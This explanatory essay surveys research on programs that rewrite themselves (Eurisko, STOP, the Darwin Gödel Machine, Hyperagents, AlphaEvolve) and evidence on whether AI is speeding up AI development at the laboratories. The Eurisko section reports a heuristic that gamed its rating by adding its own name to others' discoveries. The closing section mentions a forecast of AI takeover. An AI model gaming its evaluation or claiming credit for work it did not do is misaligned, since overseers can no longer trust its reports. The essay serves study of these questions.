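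His argument is strongest where the environment is hard to simulate. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can simulate Go exactly. No computer can yet simulate a human body well enough to replace a clinical trial, so even if an AI designed better drugs, finding out whether patients lived longer could still take years.

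## Have programs that rewrite themselves become better at improving?

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building Eurisko, a program that could edit its own rules for making discoveries. Its predecessor, AM, had explored mathematics with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to look at extreme cases, which led AM from counting the divisors of numbers to the primes, which have very few. AM eventually stopped finding anything interesting, and Lenat blamed its fixed heuristics, so in Eurisko heuristics could change other heuristics and even themselves.

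In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller. The fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships, and it won. Another Eurisko fleet won the following year, after the organisers had changed the rules. But Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's output and removed bad heuristics, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory.

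Eurisko also had trouble judging its own changes. One new heuristic quickly received almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko stalled too. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* says that its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown suggested that programs of this sort have difficulty because small changes to a heuristic usually produce nonsense. AM had written its mathematical definitions in the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful one, but heuristics were longer programs.

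### An improver that improves itself

A language model can suggest sensible changes to a program. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used this ability in a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, scoring each version by the average quality of the solutions it produced for a set of tasks. Each improver wrote the next one, while the language model stayed the same.

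The main test used strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. A few labels were wrong, and a solution had to predict the correct labels for new strings. Averaged over five runs, the improver produced better solutions with GPT-4 after rewriting itself one to three times. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improver got worse. STOP built each new improver from the latest one and kept no archive of earlier versions, so a bad rewrite could also spoil later ones.

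One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five new tasks, though the gains varied widely. The average score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a problem about satisfying logical formulas, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on one about assigning facilities to locations.

The improver had become better at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues caution that such an improver isn't necessarily better at improving itself. They don't call the result full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. GPT-4 also based many of the new strategies on familiar ideas, such as genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine candidate solutions.

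### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with test scores. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen, and so are those with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
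2. Show a language model the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step lets the system get through a temporary decline. An agent with a clumsy new search tool might score a few points lower, but one of its descendants could fix the tool and overtake every other agent. Natural selection crosses a fitness valley in the same way, except that the archive never loses the lower-scoring intermediate agents.

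The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and ways to handle long texts.

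The agents also seem to have become better at editing. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every edit, the system improved less than when each new agent edited itself. They had expected this because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It also could not edit the second step of the loop, which decides what to change next. People had written that step's instructions with programming in mind.

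### Hyperagents

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, then led an attempt to remove some of these limits. Being good at a task usually doesn't make a program good at rewriting itself. A program that writes better poems, for instance, is no better at debugging its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent itself.

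The starting program was very simple. Its task agent made a single call to a language model. Its meta agent had the same two kinds of tool as the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent and was told only to modify any part of the code. The meta agent could also look up how earlier versions had scored and how many attempts remained.

The researchers ran the system five times, with 100 attempts each, on two subjects at once. In paper review, the program reads an AI paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. The program practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible.

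The table gives the median test scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
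| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. With only five runs of each, a difference could be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the full system won all five paired comparisons.

The zeros for paper review make the gap look larger than it is. The starting program didn't put its answers in the required format, so it got no credit even when its verdict on a paper was correct. A program that answered "accept" every time, in the right format, would have scored about 0.5. So up to 0.5 of the rise to 0.710 could come from fixing the format, which would leave about 0.2 for better reviewing.

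The formatting fault may also have affected the robot scores. If a version failed a short preliminary test in either subject, it got zero for all the remaining tasks in both. A version that wrote good robot rewards but couldn't format a review would therefore have got zero for the remaining robot tasks.

Still, a fixed meta agent usually failed to repair the fault in 100 attempts, although it used a capable model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to write its edits. The problem may have been a lack of suitable instructions. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to the two subjects, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the full system's lead over this customised version was not statistically significant. Much of the full system's achievement was probably working out the kind of guidance that a programmer could have written at the start.

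The robots' behaviour visibly differed, though. The obvious formula rewards the robot directly for its height, so the robot stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348. The customised version often got no further than this. The full system almost always found formulas that made the robot jump, even though jumping requires it to crouch first and briefly lose height.

### What the programs changed in their own search

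The meta agents built tools to track their own experiments. One wrote a program that recorded the score of every version and calculated whether recent scores were rising or falling. Another change added a memory file for conclusions and plans, which later versions could read.

In one run, version 55 predicted 63 per cent of the decisions correctly but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was more balanced and got 61 per cent right. Version 66 accepted nearly everything and got only 52 per cent right. The meta agent noted in its memory file that an earlier change had gone too far, and planned to combine the strictness of version 55 with the balance of version 64. It then wrote explicit grounds for rejection into the next version's prompt.

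The program used its memory file as a laboratory notebook. The notes stayed useful when the program moved to a different subject, because advice such as "compare with the best earlier version before changing anything" applies to almost any task.

### Moving the meta agent to a new subject

*Hyperagents* contains an experiment very close to Yudkowsky's windfall test for recursion. The researchers took meta agents that had developed while working on paper review and robot rewards, and had them improve a task agent that grades solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, so that it could edit the task agent but not itself, and allowed it 50 attempts. The measure, imp@50, is the best resulting task agent's test score minus the initial task agent's score.

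| Part moved from the earlier run | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that a program has made itself better at improving. The evolved meta agents did well in every run on a subject they had never worked on, while the original meta agent nearly always failed. The gain came almost entirely from the meta agent. When the researchers repeated this with agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, the median gain was zero.

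The size of the gain is again hard to interpret, because the task agents' initial score of zero came from another formatting failure. An evolved meta agent could also call the language model more often during each attempt, so it achieved more in 50 attempts but might not have achieved more with the same amount of computing.

A longer experiment tested whether the advantage lasts by letting the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 attempts. Programs that began with the evolved agents reached a median of 0.640, and programs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The evolved agents had provided a head start, which the other programs nearly made up by improving their own meta agents. The 0.640 was also barely higher than the 0.630 that frozen meta agents had reached in 50 attempts.

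Zhang and colleagues point out that progress gets harder near the top of a scale, so small gains there may be worth more than they appear. In another run, the program started from a human-designed grader that scored 56.1 per cent on the full set of problems. The revised grader scored 60.1 per cent, mainly because it was better at recognising partly correct solutions.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred attempts, as Ord expects when a fixed model keeps redesigning its own scaffold. The paper suggests that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible. The language model that wrote every edit was also fixed throughout. The paper doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

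### Can a program choose its own parents?

In the main experiments, people had written the rule for choosing which version to edit next. It gives each version the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose m is 0.6. A version that scores 0.6 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 0.5 and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it, despite its lower score.

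In a separate experiment, the researchers started with a rule that chose parents at random and let the program rewrite it. In every run, the program soon came up with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to the scores of rarely tried options. In some runs, it also made itself explore more whenever progress stalled.

The final score, averaged over both subjects, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rule the programs wrote and 0.532 with the human rule, a short formula. None of the differences was significant. The programs had rediscovered a textbook method and added to it, but their rules became complicated and sensitive to their settings.

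### Deliberate edits and a population

Removing the archive did about as much harm as keeping the meta agent fixed. Without the archive, each new version replaced the last, so a bad edit affected every later version. With an archive, the system can go back to an earlier version and try another direction.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents therefore combine two ways of searching. A language model examines what went wrong and makes a change meant to fix it, as an engineer would. The system also keeps many variants and uses test results to choose which ones have more descendants, as in evolution. It needs the population because the model often can't predict which edits will help. The AI in Yudkowsky's argument, which fully understands its own code, would need to try far fewer alternatives.

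Selection can also favour the wrong versions, because an agent with a high score may be hard to improve further, while one with a lower score has better descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues published in 2025, with identifying and addressing this mismatch. Their system rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its descendants average 40 per cent, while agent B solves 45 per cent and its descendants average 60 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to edit B's code next. In effect, it selects directly for evolvability, which natural selection rarely does.

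*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed how the agents use the archive. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failed task before each edit. In the new system, an agent can also compare its work on two tasks to see whether it makes the same mistake in both, or compare its own attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded because it ran the tests before changing anything, for example, the first can write that habit into its own code. Like sexual reproduction, this lets separate lineages share useful traits, but the agent tries to adapt the trait to its own design rather than shuffling the code at random.

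The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine started from the same agent, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the fixed language model, and had the same number of edits and test runs. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2 per cent. On a similar number of SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3 to 73.3 per cent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3 per cent.

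The gap on SWE-bench is only three tasks, and few runs were repeated. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between lineages, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6 per cent. This is slightly below the score of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison, so chance probably shifts scores by a few points up or down.

The improved scaffold also worked with other language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 75 per cent with the one evolved with Qwen. The evolved scaffold therefore contained methods that a different, larger model could use, not just corrections for Qwen's particular weaknesses.

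However, researchers, not the programs, designed the rating by descendants and the comparison between lineages, and each change then stayed fixed for the whole run. So a good part of the progress in self-improvement from one system to the next came from people.

### Improving without test scores

Most of these systems use a lot of computing on tests. In the experiments on paper review and robot rewards, a run of 100 attempts processed about 84 million word fragments, about 51 million of them to test the new versions. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to do without test scores altogether.

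The ELITE system first lists several weaknesses in the current agent's code. It writes a separate fix for each, applies each fix to its own copy of that code, and discards any version that fails basic checks, such as whether the code compiles. A language model then reads the remaining versions, selects the fixes it predicts will work together, and combines them into a single new agent. The new agent must pass stricter checks before it replaces the current one. No agent attempts a benchmark task during this process.

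On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software faults, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3 per cent but took 3.2 times as long.

ELITE works more like an engineer than the other systems do, since it judges a change by reading the code. For changes to a coding agent's scaffold, a language model's opinion was nearly as good a guide to what counts as an improvement as hundreds of test runs. This may be an easy case, because programmers have written a great deal about how to build coding agents, and a model can draw on that when it reads a proposed change. It would have no comparable literature to draw on when judging which change would make a better theory of protein folding.

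The system still needed basic checks to protect it from its own mistakes, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed them. ELITE also kept some of evolution's variety by building several alternatives in each generation before combining them.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

All of these programs left their language model unchanged, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has helped to train the models it runs on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to some problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. The loop is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it evolves solutions to the user's problem rather than AlphaEvolve itself.

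*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Neural networks spend much of their time on such multiplications. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up one of them, which made that piece of code 23 per cent faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve uses to write its changes, by 1 per cent.

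The feedback was real but small. Making a piece of code 23 per cent faster cuts its running time by about 19 per cent. If that saving shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the code took up only about a twentieth of the run, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter. Faster training also makes the next model better at writing changes only if the developers use the saved time to train it further.

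People still did much of the work around the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematicians and other experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues said that AlphaEvolve's gains to its own underlying models were moderate and that each turn of the loop took months, because Google has to train a new Gemini model before AlphaEvolve can use it.

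## Has AI work on AI sped up progress in the laboratories?

Inside an AI company, AI can help change the parts that most self-rewriting programs leave fixed, including the weights, the training methods and the chips. The companies are therefore a larger test of Yudkowsky's argument, although no single program there edits itself. At Anthropic, the language model Claude writes much of the code, people and automated tests check it, and large numbers of chips train a new model, which then helps with the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen in an arrangement like this, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. A growing share of work done by AI doesn't prove that they do.

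### How much of the work AI does

Nearly all the figures come from the laboratories. Claude writes about 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, or accepts into its working systems. The share was below 5 per cent before the company previewed Claude Code, its coding agent, in early 2025, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Each engineer merges about eight times as much code as in 2024. But a model may write ten lines where an engineer would have written two, so more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

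Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small language model. The speed-up rose from threefold to 52-fold in under a year. That is a large gain in skill, but the test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains commercial models, which is one reason why AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

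In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that people supervise only the general direction. The share was 26 per cent in August, up from 1 per cent or less early in the year, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) also reports. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

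In the same month, OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration" that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human help. A chart from the report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This spending indicates how heavily researchers use the agents but doesn't measure how much they discover with them.

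Staff surveys give the largest estimates but are the least reliable. In April, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

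People can be wrong about whether AI helps them. In early 2025 METR decided at random, for each task, whether experienced programmers could use AI. The programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when it was allowed. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for programmers who had taken part before and 4 per cent for new recruits, though neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. The true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment often missed the programmers and tasks that gained most from AI.

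### Why faster coding can leave research almost as slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 20 days writing code and 30 days deciding what to try and checking the results. They spend the other 50 days waiting for experiments to run. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up different parts.

| Change | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 8 times as fast | 82.5 days | 1.21-fold |
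| Coding 52 times as fast | 80.4 days | 1.24-fold |
| Coding, deciding and checking 8 times as fast | 56.3 days | 1.78-fold |
| Everything twice as fast | 50 days | 2-fold |

Going from 8-fold to 52-fold faster coding saves only about two days, again because of Amdahl's law. The same limit appeared at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

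The example is too simple because it treats the work as a fixed sequence. Researchers who finish their code sooner can prepare more experiments, if they have the chips to run them, and a good AI could also save time by choosing better experiments. Computing power may still be a serious constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments.

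The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. In an Anthropic test of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But making one good decision is easier than running a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder task in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by giving agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but the results suggest that the agents were still limited by their judgement, though no longer by their coding.

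### Has the overall pace changed?

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Coding agents were still very limited then, so they can't explain much of that change. The pace has been fairly steady since. Epoch put it at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and at about 14 in data up to September 2026.

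Anthropic's recent models had already led some people to suspect a new acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought it was too early to tell, because the strongest evidence was a single model, Mythos, and Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. On Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from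 March 2024 to October 2025. It thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's main doubt. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Most of the benefit came from researchers using AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

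*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are right, they are consistent with the much smaller overall figure. If AI made 52 of the 100 days in the example 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would take 52.3 days, a 1.9-fold speed-up.

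Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

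The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on harder-to-check ones. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Epoch's steady trend and METR's doubling can both be correct, because METR looked at one company and included unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos but no other change of pace. He reports that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate in the document for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7-fold. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

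### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

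The measured acceleration alone can't show whether the true value is above or below 2, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra's case is stronger because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and METR thinks the pace could increase further.

The pace of progress could double and then hold steady, so passing the threshold would not show that the growth law had changed. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one year of faster progress can't show whether it will compound.

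### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues tried to calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they follow one turn of the loop:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that doubling one doubles the other.
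2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index.
3. More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this step well.

The loop sustains itself if the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency are enough to double research effort again. Each point must therefore add roughly 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to sustain the loop.

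Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made research four times as productive over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point would have added about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The fourfold figure is probably too high, and human labour is only one input to research. So the loop was probably below the threshold on average over that period, although the gain per point seems to have been rising.

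A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 per cent per point instead of the necessary 15, each point of progress from people and additional chips would lead to another 0.6 of a point, which would lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points. Progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, but would still slow down if staff and computing power stopped growing.

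METR's estimate of a doubling therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, since a strength of 0.5 would be enough in this simple calculation. The calculation assumes that the strength stays constant and that the feedback has had time to build up. Neither is certain at a company whose models change every few months.

In September the writer Ramez Naam drew a more sceptical conclusion from much of the same public evidence. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is comparable, its present value is 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster than with no loop. Only the bottom of METR's range is close to that. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster overall progress, but METR's internal data have weakened that argument considerably.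 He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

His other arguments don't depend on the recent pace. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises them. They include OpenAI's evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and the argument that each increase in capability will probably bring a smaller speed-up than the last. The article also describes how the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more. Rising costs would make it harder for a company to keep accelerating, even if AI did more of the research.

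### Why an acceleration might fade

AI may speed up only the parts of AI development that are easiest to check. Suppose training involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. After that, even if the improved step used no computing power at all, it would reduce the total by only another half a unit. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt.

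Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If it can reach only the low ones, the harvest goes quickly at first and then depends on people again. A better robot would reach higher, so progress with any one generation of agents could stall while progress across generations continued. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a lot from such agents. Noahpinion reports that he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has recently advanced very quickly by combining persistence with a wide range of known techniques. But AI researchers usually can't check a new training method without running a costly experiment, as mathematicians often can with a proof.

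METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

In a research note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill (METR, 2026) describe the calibration of the economic model as "very loose" and a first draft. They say that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

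### Whether recursive self-improvement has begun

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic had said in June that it was "not there yet", but it was using a stricter definition. The METR note finds that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others, including Anthropic, require full autonomy, or growth faster than exponential. By the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement has clearly begun. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which implies that it doesn't think it has reached full autonomy either.

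METR's report nevertheless changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that progress would be relatively smooth, now expects it to become very rapid soon. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. These forecasts show how seriously some specialists take the report, but they add little independent evidence of how strong the loop is.

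Better data could narrow the disagreement. To estimate how much a more capable model adds to research effort, Cunningham and colleagues need to know what share of research budgets the laboratories spend on running AI agents, but they found no public figures. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see which limits their progress. They also propose a cheaper version in which laboratories vary the amount of AI labour instead.
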